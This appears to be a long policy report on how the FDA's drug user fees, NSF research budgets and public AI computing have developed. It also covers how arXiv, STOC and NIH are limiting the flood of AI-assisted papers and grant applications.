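The 1986 framework left genetically engineered medicines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already decided whether companies could sell any new drug in the United States. Since 1992, fees from the drug industry have covered a growing share of the cost of those decisions. The FDA's budget for drug review can therefore grow with the work, unlike the IAEA's budget for inspections.

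### Thalidomide, AIDS and slow reviews

Until 1962 a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency raised no objection within a fixed period. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data, and she still had not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

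Reviewers had far more evidence to read, and by the 1980s they typically took more than two years to review a new drug. Many drugs reached patients in Europe first. People with AIDS, who had almost no treatments, made the harm caused by delays much more visible, and in October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The agency could move quickly when it made a drug a priority, and in 1987 it had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in under four months. But it did not have enough reviewers to review every application that quickly.

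### What the fees buy

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies and hire reviewers with the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and only on top of what it was already spending.

A company pays a fee with each application and an annual fee for each brand-name drug it already sells. In fiscal 2026 the fees were $4,682,003 for an application with clinical data and $442,213 per drug, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Some applicants pay nothing, including many small businesses with their first drug and companies with drugs for rare diseases. The annual fees are meant to supply 80% of the FDA's fee income, which keeps it fairly steady. That income used to depend more on applications. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration*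 (2002) found that between 1998 and 2002 the agency collected $57 million less than expected because fewer applications arrived, even though its reviewers had more work.

In return, the FDA promises to decide by a certain date, whether or not it approves the drug. Its target was to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months for 1997 and within 10 months for 2002. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which the FDA expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA now starts counting about two months after it receives the application.

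The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate new targets, and Congress has generally accepted their agreement unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

The table shows how drug review has grown. The figures for 1993 and 2001 come from GAO. The latest staff and fee figures come from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, and the latest approval times come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

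| | 1993 | 2001 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review staff (full-time equivalents) | about 1,300 | about 2,300 | 5,153 |
| Fees spent | $9 million | $161 million | $1,360 million |
| Fees as a share of review spending | 7% | nearly 50% | 77% |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fee programme with the whole improvement. But a 2003 study in *Health Affairs* found that the programme had not affected approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors argued that reviews get faster when the FDA has more staff, whoever pays them. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the fees paid for most of the thousand extra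 staff. Congress could have used tax money to hire the same people, but had not.

Staff numbers have more than doubled since 2001, while applications rose only from 134 in fiscal 2000, by GAO's count, to 157 in fiscal 2025, by the FDA's. Much of the extra work is advising companies that are still developing a drug. Reviewers told GAO that one full meeting with a company took 125 to 545 hours of staff time, mostly for preparation.

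### How deadlines and fees changed the agency

The FDA can meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems to fix, without approving or finally rejecting the drug. GAO found that this was happening more often. The FDA approved 54% of standard applications at the first attempt in 1998 but only 37% in 2001. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from about 13 months to 20, even though the deadlines had become stricter. First-attempt approvals have since recovered, reaching 68% for standard applications filed in fiscal 2024, according to the FDA.

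While drug review grew, the number of FDA staff working on everything else, including food, medical devices and generic drugs, fell from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000, and inspections of device manufacturers declined. One reason was the rule that fees had to come on top of existing spending. If the FDA spent less of its own money on drug review than the law required, it would lose the right to collect fees and have to lay off reviewers. It could not be sure of the amount until the year's end, so to be safe it spent more than the minimum every year. It also had to find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress had not funded. An agency that charges for one kind of work has a strong reason to protect it at the expense of its other work, including work that may matter more to public health.

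### Faster approval and drug safety

For the first ten years, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on the market. Of the new drugs approved from 1993 to 1996, companies later withdrew 1.56% (about two drugs) for safety reasons, according to GAO. For those approved from 1997 to 2000, the share was 5.34% (about seven drugs). Between the eight years before the fees and the eight years after, the share rose only from 3.10% to 3.47%, or roughly one extra drug. The FDA correctly objected that the four-year figures depended on very few withdrawals, though with so few, a real increase cannot be ruled out either.

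In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reasoned that if deadlines make reviewers rush, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds that the company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds that it would later carry the FDA's strongest warning were 4.4 times as high. The first estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law obliges the FDA to meet the deadlines, so reviewers could have taken longer.

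FDA staff replied in the journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no significant difference. Carpenter's team corrected the data and got weaker results, but maintained that the association was real. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

Rushing is one possible explanation, but reviewers may also approve the easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones for the final weeks. Drugs approved just after a deadline make a better comparison, because they are probably about as difficult to review, but reviewers had more time.

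Slow reviews also harm patients, who have to wait for drugs that work. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the fees saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients earlier. To estimate the harm, they assumed that the fee programme had caused every safety withdrawal since it began and that nobody had benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Even under those assumptions, the loss was at most about 56,000 years of life.

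The lowest estimate of the benefit is therefore two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm. But the benefit estimate converts an economic gain into years of life and attributes the faster reviews to the fee programme, a link that the Health Affairs study disputed. The harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on the market despite serious side effects. Faster reviews were still probably worthwhile, because every month that a good drug is delayed harms patients who would have benefited from it.

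### The charge of capture

The FDA gets 77% of its drug-review budget from the companies it regulates, which makes it an obvious candidate for regulatory capture. Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, cited a 1998 survey by the consumer group Public Citizen in which FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency had approved in the previous three years. This is worrying, but managers at any regulator sometimes overrule their staff on close cases, and the survey did not show that the fees led to these approvals.

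The FDA has little financial reason to favour a particular company. The agency pools the fees and sets a target for the total in advance, so approving another drug mainly divides the same total among more products. A witness told a U.S. House hearing in 2002 that paying a fee "in no way guarantees approval". According to Outsourcing-Pharma, the Health Affairs study found no special treatment for larger firms.

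The industry as a whole has much more influence, because it negotiates what the FDA will do with the money. The latest agreement took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had seven consultation meetings, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). The last meeting took half an hour and confirmed that the negotiations were over. A month earlier, consumer groups had raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to separate minutes from the FDA (2026).

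The industry can win concessions unrelated to how fast the FDA works. The FDA had wanted to charge companies a $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trial abroad. By April the two sides were instead discussing a $2 million discount for running it in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The FDA cannot easily abandon such talks, because without an agreement it could lose the money that pays most of its reviewers.

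### Staff losses since 2025

Fee income did not protect the FDA from government staff cuts. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs. The department said it would spare drug reviewers, but many people left the drug and biologics divisions anyway. In November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies and was still waiting for the Senate to confirm a new commissioner (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The NRC has had similar trouble replacing experienced staff.

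The FDA's financial report barely shows these losses. Staffing for drug review rose from 5,001 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 to 5,153 in fiscal 2025, and the payroll paid from fees rose by about 6%. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry negotiators asked why. This may be partly because the staffing figure measures paid hours, including approved leave, so it counts employees who are at home on full pay. The main drug centre shrank slightly, and most of the growth was at headquarters and in the centre that handles vaccines and other biological products. The FDA also ended the year with $414 million in unspent fees, up from $297 million, so a lack of money did not keep it from hiring.

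Reviews have slowed less than the departures would suggest. The FDA reported that it met or exceeded 8 of its 10 review targets in fiscal 2025. But the bank RBC Capital Markets found that the agency completed only 78% of approvals on time in the second half of 2025, compared with 85% to 90% in the past. RBC blamed short staffing, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Many reviews last ten months or more, so neither figure would show the full effect of the departures. The agency's performance has also become harder to judge, partly because staff losses helped prevent the FDA from reporting official figures on its reviews of generic animal drugs after September 7, 2025.

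### AI at the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language model that helps them write and summarise reports, and in December it announced AI agents for reviews and inspections. The number of AI uses it reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Since then the chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and the commissioner who championed these tools have all left. The FDA now calls AI "Super Intelligence", under a September 2026 executive order (FDA, 2026).

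There is little public evidence about how reliable the tools are. CNN reported in July 2025 that employees had caught Elsa inventing studies, but models have improved a great deal since then, and the FDA does not appear to have published error rates for the current version. The agency is unusually well placed to test the tools, because it has decades of finished reviews and knows which drugs later proved dangerous. It could give Elsa old applications, with later information removed, and count how many of the known problems Elsa found and how many nonexistent problems it reported.

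Nobody outside the FDA knows how many AI-enabled devices or AI-designed drugs are awaiting a decision, because the agency generally keeps pending applications confidential. Its list of authorised AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025. FDA officials said at a conference in June 2026 that more submissions involved AI, according to RAPS's *DIA*, but many of the applicants may have used it to analyse data rather than to design a drug.

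Devices based on generative AI also raise a problem of authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question how far the FDA's powers extend over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA regulates medical devices, but the states license doctors, so authority is split much as it is for self-driving cars.

If AI produces many more promising drugs, they will first reach the FDA as requests to begin human trials. Companies pay no separate fee for these requests, and they pay application fees only years later, if the trials succeed. The FDA can raise its total fees when it forecasts a lasting increase in work, but it still has to hire the staff. In fiscal 2025 the main drug centre filled one of the four reviewer posts it had created with this extra money.

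### The 2027 renewal

The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA published a proposed agreement for the next five years in August 2026, and the government must send Congress the final version by January 15, 2027. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the proposal as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before and to include less hiring. The current agreement paid for 352 new posts. Hiring fewer people makes some sense while the agency cannot fill its vacancies, but it would leave the FDA poorly prepared if AI does bring a surge of new drugs.

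One proposed change would let the FDA extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Reviewers with a few questions left could take more time instead of rushing or sending the application back. The agreement would also add a meeting about a company's factory three to six months before the company applies for approval. The Chamber supports this because manufacturing problems are a leading reason the FDA turns down drugs, even those with strong clinical results.

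The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but an FDA official does not expect that to affect the renewal of the fees, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would have to rely on its reserve, which was enough for about eleven and a half weeks at the end of fiscal 2025.

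## Public research budgets and computing, from Sputnik to AI

The FDA collects more in fees when drug companies bring it more work, but basic research has no such income because most of its discoveries can't be sold. Governments therefore fund it from taxes and set its budget each year. The main American funder of basic research outside medicine is the National Science Foundation (NSF). After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Congress more than tripled the NSF's budget in a single year. AI has now similarly moved ahead of publicly funded science, but the White House has twice asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, and Congress has kept it roughly level.

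### The response to Sputnik

Sputnik alarmed Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. The launch also made them doubt their schools and laboratories. The NSF, which Congress had founded in 1950, was the obvious agency to respond, but it was tiny. Its first real budget, for fiscal 1952, was $3.5 million, according to *The National Science Foundation*, a short history by Mazuzan, the agency's historian.

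The NSF had $40 million for fiscal 1958, which began three months before Sputnik's launch. Congress gave it $134 million for fiscal 1959 and nearly $500 million by 1968. As a share of the economy, the 1968 budget was almost twice what the NSF gets today.

Less than half of NSF's budget increase in 1959 went to research. The agency's *Program Activities of the National Science Foundation* records that its support for basic research rose from about $25 million to almost $65 million. NSF also spent far more on summer institutes for schoolteachers and on new courses in physics, biology, chemistry and mathematics.

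The Defense Department set up an agency for advanced research in February 1958, and Congress created the space agency NASA that July. Federal spending on research and development doubled in four years, according to *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, a timeline from The Science Coalition, which lobbies for such spending. The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 added roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages in schools.

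The money worked fastest where a programme already existed. The NSF had paid for its first institute for high school teachers in 1954, and by the summer of 1957 there were institutes in all but five states, so it could expand them at once. Buildings took much longer. In June 1957, four months before Sputnik, the NSF had reported that university laboratories were worn out and would soon have to hold many more students. But it didn't begin grants for graduate laboratories until 1960, and most of that money went to new construction only after 1962. In June 1962 its board approved grants to turn a second tier of universities into "centers of excellence", but the NSF had to postpone them because Congress did not provide the extra money. Mazuzan writes that even after a decade of building, student numbers had apparently grown faster than the space for them.

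Training new scientists took longer still. The education act offered 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. A student who took up a three-year fellowship in the autumn of 1959 would finish in 1962 at the earliest. American universities awarded about 8,800 doctorates in all subjects in 1958, 11,500 in 1962 and 16,300 in 1965. The oldest baby boomers turned 19 in 1965, so the baby boom does not explain the rise. Congress tripled the NSF's budget in one year, but the first students it recruited did not graduate until about four years later, and the annual number of doctorates took seven years to nearly double.

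### Two years of proposed cuts

The table shows the NSF's recent budgets in billions of dollars. Fiscal years now begin in October, so fiscal 2027 started two months ago. The 2025 budget and the 2026 proposals come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The final 2026 figure comes from *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*, published by the engineering society ASME. The White House and House figures for 2027 come from COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate's plan comes from McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

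| Fiscal year | White House request | House proposal | Senate proposal | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | | 9.06 |
| 2026 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.75 |
| 2027 | about 3.9 | 7.0 | slightly above 8.75 | undecided |

Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and a stopgap law keeps spending at the 2026 level until December 11, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

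Congress has protected the NSF from the cuts, but it has not given the agency the growth it promised. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for 2026. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and Congress provided less than half that amount. Adjusted for inflation, the NSF's budget was only $195 million larger in 2025 than in 2003.

When a research budget stays flat, money for any new priority has to come from older ones. The NSF's main research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026, about $7.18 billion. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, shows that the directorate for turning research into technology gained $283 million over those two years, while the six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. Social science lost 40% and biology 27%, although Congress had said no directorate should lose more than 5%. In an earlier essay, *Hard Times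 at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Widder partly blames laws that gave the agency new duties without the money to carry them out. After Sputnik, Congress had funded the new programmes in addition to the old ones.

The White House also sought cuts to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in both years, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress instead gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, by the Senate Appropriations Committee's count. For 2027, the House has proposed around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). That implies a 2026 budget of about $1.16 billion, so the House figure must exclude some of the $1.85 billion, probably money that members of Congress had earmarked for particular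 projects.

### Computing for researchers

Most university scientists cannot afford the computers that AI companies use. In January 2024 the NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and AI models from public agencies and companies. For 2026 the House committee proposed $25 million for NAIRR and the Senate committee proposed $30 million. Hourihan (2025) told two senators in *The American Science Acceleration Project* that the Association of American Universities thinks NAIRR needs $440 million a year. The NSF also requested $201 million for a single large computing facility at the University of Texas at Austin.

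President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers, data and automated labs at its national laboratories into one platform for AI research. It gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem, but an executive order cannot provide new money.

Britain's own AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. *A New National Purpose* (Boakye, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Tony Blair Institute, welcomes this but calls for the programme to create scientific datasets as well. In the European Union, a joint body called EuroHPC buys supercomputers with money from the EU and member countries. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about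 24,000 AI chips.

These are large machines by academic standards, but companies spend far more. Dubach's blog post *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* compares the more than $250 billion that big technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025 with $3.3 billion a year of federal spending on AI research, a ratio of 75 to 1. But that ratio uses two years of company spending and only one year of government spending. At the same annual rate, the government spent about $6.6 billion over the two years, which makes the ratio about 38 to 1. This comparison is still loose, because company data centres mostly serve paying customers and much of the government's money pays for people. Dubach also estimates that the NAIRR pilot gave academics a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

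### How far academic science has fallen behind

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues from the MIT research group FutureTech measured which AI models scientists use. They collected about 522,000 papers that cited any of 1,629 models and used the sentences around each citation to judge whether the scientists had used the model, adapted it or only mentioned it.

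The share of all publications that used AI models grew from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, but the models scientists used fell behind new ones in size. In 2015, the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model developers were building. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in scientific use. The models scientists used were on average 3.3 years old in chemistry and 6 years old in physics.

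The difference in size exaggerates the problem. Vision models, which analyse images, accounted for 62% of scientific use, while about half of the models developers built were language models, which tend to be much larger. A biologist counting cells under a microscope may not need a bigger model. The age of the models scientists use is more worrying, because a newer model of the same kind would often do the job better. The data end in 2024 and miss any use that scientists did not cite, such as asking a chatbot to write code. MIT FutureTech remains "cautiously ambivalent" about AI companies' predictions of a scientific revolution in *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), but agrees that AI is transforming research.

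### Why money is slow to help

Research funders know that they are slow. In November 2025, funders and research organisations from the G7 countries, the EU and Spain met in Ottawa to discuss AI. Mark Daley, the AI scholar in residence at Canada's science and engineering funder, NSERC, writes in the opening message of its *2025 Research 7+ Meeting Report* that "Institutions like ours struggle with 'sudden'". Daley notes that universities and funders run on multi-year cycles for training, tenure, procurement and evaluation, and asks readers to suppose that AI's research ability doubles every seven months. At that rate, AI would become about 380 times more capable during a five-year doctorate. The number is only illustrative, but it shows why a five-year research plan should not depend on a particular AI tool.

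Buying a large computer also takes years. EuroHPC chose the site for JUPITER in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and the machine opened in September 2025. Older research computers can also be poorly suited to AI. They usually handle a few very large files, while AI training often involves millions of small ones, which can overload the file system (Channing and Ghosh, 2025, *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*).

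The experts in Ottawa thought that a shortage of people was a tighter limit than a shortage of computing. Some researchers trusted AI too much and others refused to use it, in both cases because they did not understand how it worked. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict this, since a laboratory needs some knowledge of AI before it can make good use of more computing. In its 2026 request, the White House asked for slightly more money for the NSF's AI research but only $127 million for graduate fellowships, compared with the $285 million the Senate committee wanted. The government's response to Sputnik had included graduate fellowships from the start.

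Multi-year grants protect scientists from sudden cuts, but they make agencies slower to change direction, because an agency with a flat budget can redirect money only as old commitments end. Late budgets add to the delay. Congress settled the 2026 budget at the end of January 2026, four months into the fiscal year. By then, universities were already choosing their next doctoral students, and some may have admitted fewer because they feared a 57% cut that did not happen.

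Governments could save researchers some time without spending more. Fist, Burga and Hwang say in *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the Institute for Progress think tank, that lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. The organisations in Ottawa proposed fellowships that researchers could take from one country to another, and a "time bank" for exchanging access to one another's computers. They hoped to deliver both within a year, but the plan is not binding.

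### Frontier-scale computing or data, instruments and tests

Supporters of much larger public computers worry that only AI companies will be able to study the most powerful models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found that as companies' computing advantage grew, purely academic teams became less common in research that needs a lot of computing. They expect universities to play a smaller part in evaluating and criticising the most powerful models.

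Trišović and colleagues add that papers using larger models appear in more prominent journals. After controlling for field and year, they found that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with 20% more citations. But laboratories that can run large models are probably already richer and better known, which could explain the extra citations. The NSF could test this by comparing applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it.

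Others would spend the money on things that companies neglect. A speaker at a meeting in Ottawa suggested that science needs a few large general models and many small specialised ones. Participants said that simple statistical methods had beaten newer AI models in some environmental modelling. For controlling smells at a wastewater plant, good data and knowledge of the plant mattered more than the type of model. General models have improved since then, but they still need measurements from the plant.

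AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best example of what public science can contribute. Channing and Ghosh give much of the credit for its success to CASP, a regular contest that set research teams the same prediction problems and scored their answers. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on protein structures that scientists had measured over decades and put in a public database. The company's breakthrough relied on this data and an independent test, neither of which any company had a strong reason to create.

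Such work is tedious and does little for a scientist's career. Channing and Ghosh cite a project that spent 329.5 hours over six months making nine files from a cancer-imaging archive compatible with one another. They argue that good datasets stay useful for decades, while most models soon become obsolete. Fist and colleagues also want public money to fund AI that checks published studies by repeating them, and research on treatments that nobody can patent. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that better AI will make telescopes, particle accelerators and other instruments more valuable, since astronomers and physicists already have more hypotheses than they can test.

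The second group has the better case on training frontier models. Even with $440 million a year, NAIRR could pay for perhaps one such model in its first year. If costs kept growing at the rate Bengio and colleagues reported, the same money would cover less than a third of one the next year.

Checking the companies' work costs much less, because testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Scientists can rent access to the best models, but a company can change or withdraw a model before anyone has repeated the research that used it. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and 78% of the models scientists adopted from 2019 to 2024 were open-weight. To use them, many scientists need better access to fairly ordinary AI hardware. Channing and Ghosh cite a survey in which only 10% of scientists had state-of-the-art hardware, and report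 that waits for computing time commonly last days or weeks. Shortening those waits would probably help more scientists than building one public machine large enough to compete with the companies.

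## Papers, proofs and grant applications written with AI

Computing and better models help scientists produce more results, and AI has made papers much quicker to write. But other scientists still have to check the work, usually without pay, and reading a paper carefully is still slow. The effect is clearest at arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers made public before peer review), which now receives twice as many papers a month as it did two years ago.

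### How science checks new claims

Preprint moderators do the lightest checking. Under its *Moderation Policy* (2025), SocArXiv, a social science server, accepts scholarly work that is filed under a plausible category and whose authors are correctly identified and have the right to share it. It does not review the quality of the research.

A journal or conference sends a paper to a few specialists, called peer reviewers, who judge whether the methods support the conclusions and whether the conclusions matter. They miss many flaws. In a 1998 trial, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied found an average of two. Replication, in which another team repeats the work, is a stronger test, but it can cost as much as the original study, so scientists replicate only a small share of published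 work.

Mathematicians have no experiment to repeat, so a referee checks a proof by reading it line by line. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, notes that mathematics has avoided the replication crisis of other fields. But mathematics has many long, specialised proofs and few qualified people willing to check them carefully.

All these checks relied on writing being slow. arXiv's Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers anyone could produce, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well beyond it.

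### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so submissions took eight years to double. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Growth had gone from about 10% a year to about 40%, the rate that swamped the hypothetical office in the first section. The September papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. In the category for AI research, submissions grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response.

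On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

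arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require an endorsement from an established author for every new one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the bans at such a scale, since somebody still has to find the bad papers. A numerical limit avoids that difficulty because software can apply it without reading anything.

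Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the limit failed, because October is a day longer than September and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions might also have risen faster without the limit. But the figures suggest that prolific authors are only part of the problem. If most of the growth comes from hundreds of thousands of people each writing one more paper a year, a limit of two papers a month will do little to slow it.

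The limit is also easy to avoid for anyone with colleagues. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, but a researcher who works alone can't. Avasthi objects that arXiv is letting its volunteers' available hours set the pace of published science. A scientist with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days, and that speed doesn't make the work less genuine.

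Avasthi is right about who might lose out, but a limit of twenty-four papers a year is generous, and many fast researchers could combine several related results into one paper, which would also help readers. arXiv's moderators complain about authors who split one study into several thin papers.

SocArXiv instead restricted submissions by subject. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months, to relieve its moderators and give it time to write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026). This was cruder than arXiv's limit because it turned away papers regardless of how careful the author was or how many they had submitted. But SocArXiv ended the pause when its policy was ready, while arXiv has set no date for ending its temporary limit.

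### STOC 2027 and other conferences

In computer science, conferences review and publish much of the research that would go to journals in other fields. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the most prestigious conferences in its field, received about 800 papers in each of the two years before 2027. For 2027, its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and STOC's public list showed 1,665.

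The committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 for a conference of the old size. Outside reviewers share the load, but other conferences are asking the same people to review. STOC reports that submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 papers to 60,000.

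STOC's organisers are worried because, they write, AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, its field or the reasons for studying it. A paper can therefore be correct and valuable even if its authors cannot answer basic questions about it, which is awkward at a meeting where researchers come to learn from one another.

The new rules, which the organisers describe as experiments, limit each author to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each must come with a 20 to 30 minute video in which a human author appears on screen and explains the main ideas of the proof. Authors may use AI for the slides but not for the presentation.

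Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take at least 555 hours for all 1,665 papers. The videos probably affect authors most, because they have to learn each paper well enough to explain it and spend extra time on every submission. This extra work is like a user fee, except that it doesn't pay for any reviewers.

The rules can also be unfair. STOC's instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports requiring a video as a check on understanding, but raises the concern that judging papers by it would hurt non-native English speakers. The post also notes that the five-paper limit may hurt students whose adviser works with many students, because a student's only paper could be the adviser's sixth.

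Rules at different institutions can also clash. STOC's call for papers requires authors to post each submission on arXiv. Under arXiv's new limit, a sole author of five submissions would need three calendar months to post them all. According to STOC's explanation of its policies, the organisers publish the papers themselves, which avoids the problem.

Several conferences also ask authors to disclose their use of AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-written text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). The ban was probably impossible to enforce, but disclosure also depends on authors' honesty. HKUST Library cites a 2025 report that up to 22% of the computer science papers in one study showed signs of AI use. In a manual check of 200 of those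 papers, only 1% disclosed it.

### Grants and jobs

Grant applicants have an even stronger reason to use AI to write more, because each application is a chance at money. In July 2025, after one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a limit of six a year for each lead researcher, including revised versions of rejected applications. The limit took effect in September 2025. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, because it does not consider their ideas the applicant's own.

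NIH's limit of six applications a year stops extreme cases, but NIH said that few researchers averaged more than that. The limit therefore cannot do much about a rise in which thousands of people go from two applications to four. It also hurts applicants most when money is short. If each application has a 20% chance of success, six give a researcher a 74% chance of at least one grant. If each has a 10% chance, that falls to 47%, and a seventh application would be well worth writing. The difference would matter to a laboratory that depends on grants for its salaries, even if all its applications were good.

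Fewer applications could lead to faster decisions, which may matter more to science than faster writing. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, blekhman puts the wait from application to award at 12 to 18 months. He argues that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The essay may underrate what else AI can now do, but a model cannot shorten the time an application spends in a queue. To show that its limit on applications works, NIH would have to shorten that wait or give reviewers more time per application.

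Universities have a similar problem when they hire. A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. The group also asks committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard (quoted in Fortnow, *How Will We Judge?*, 2026).

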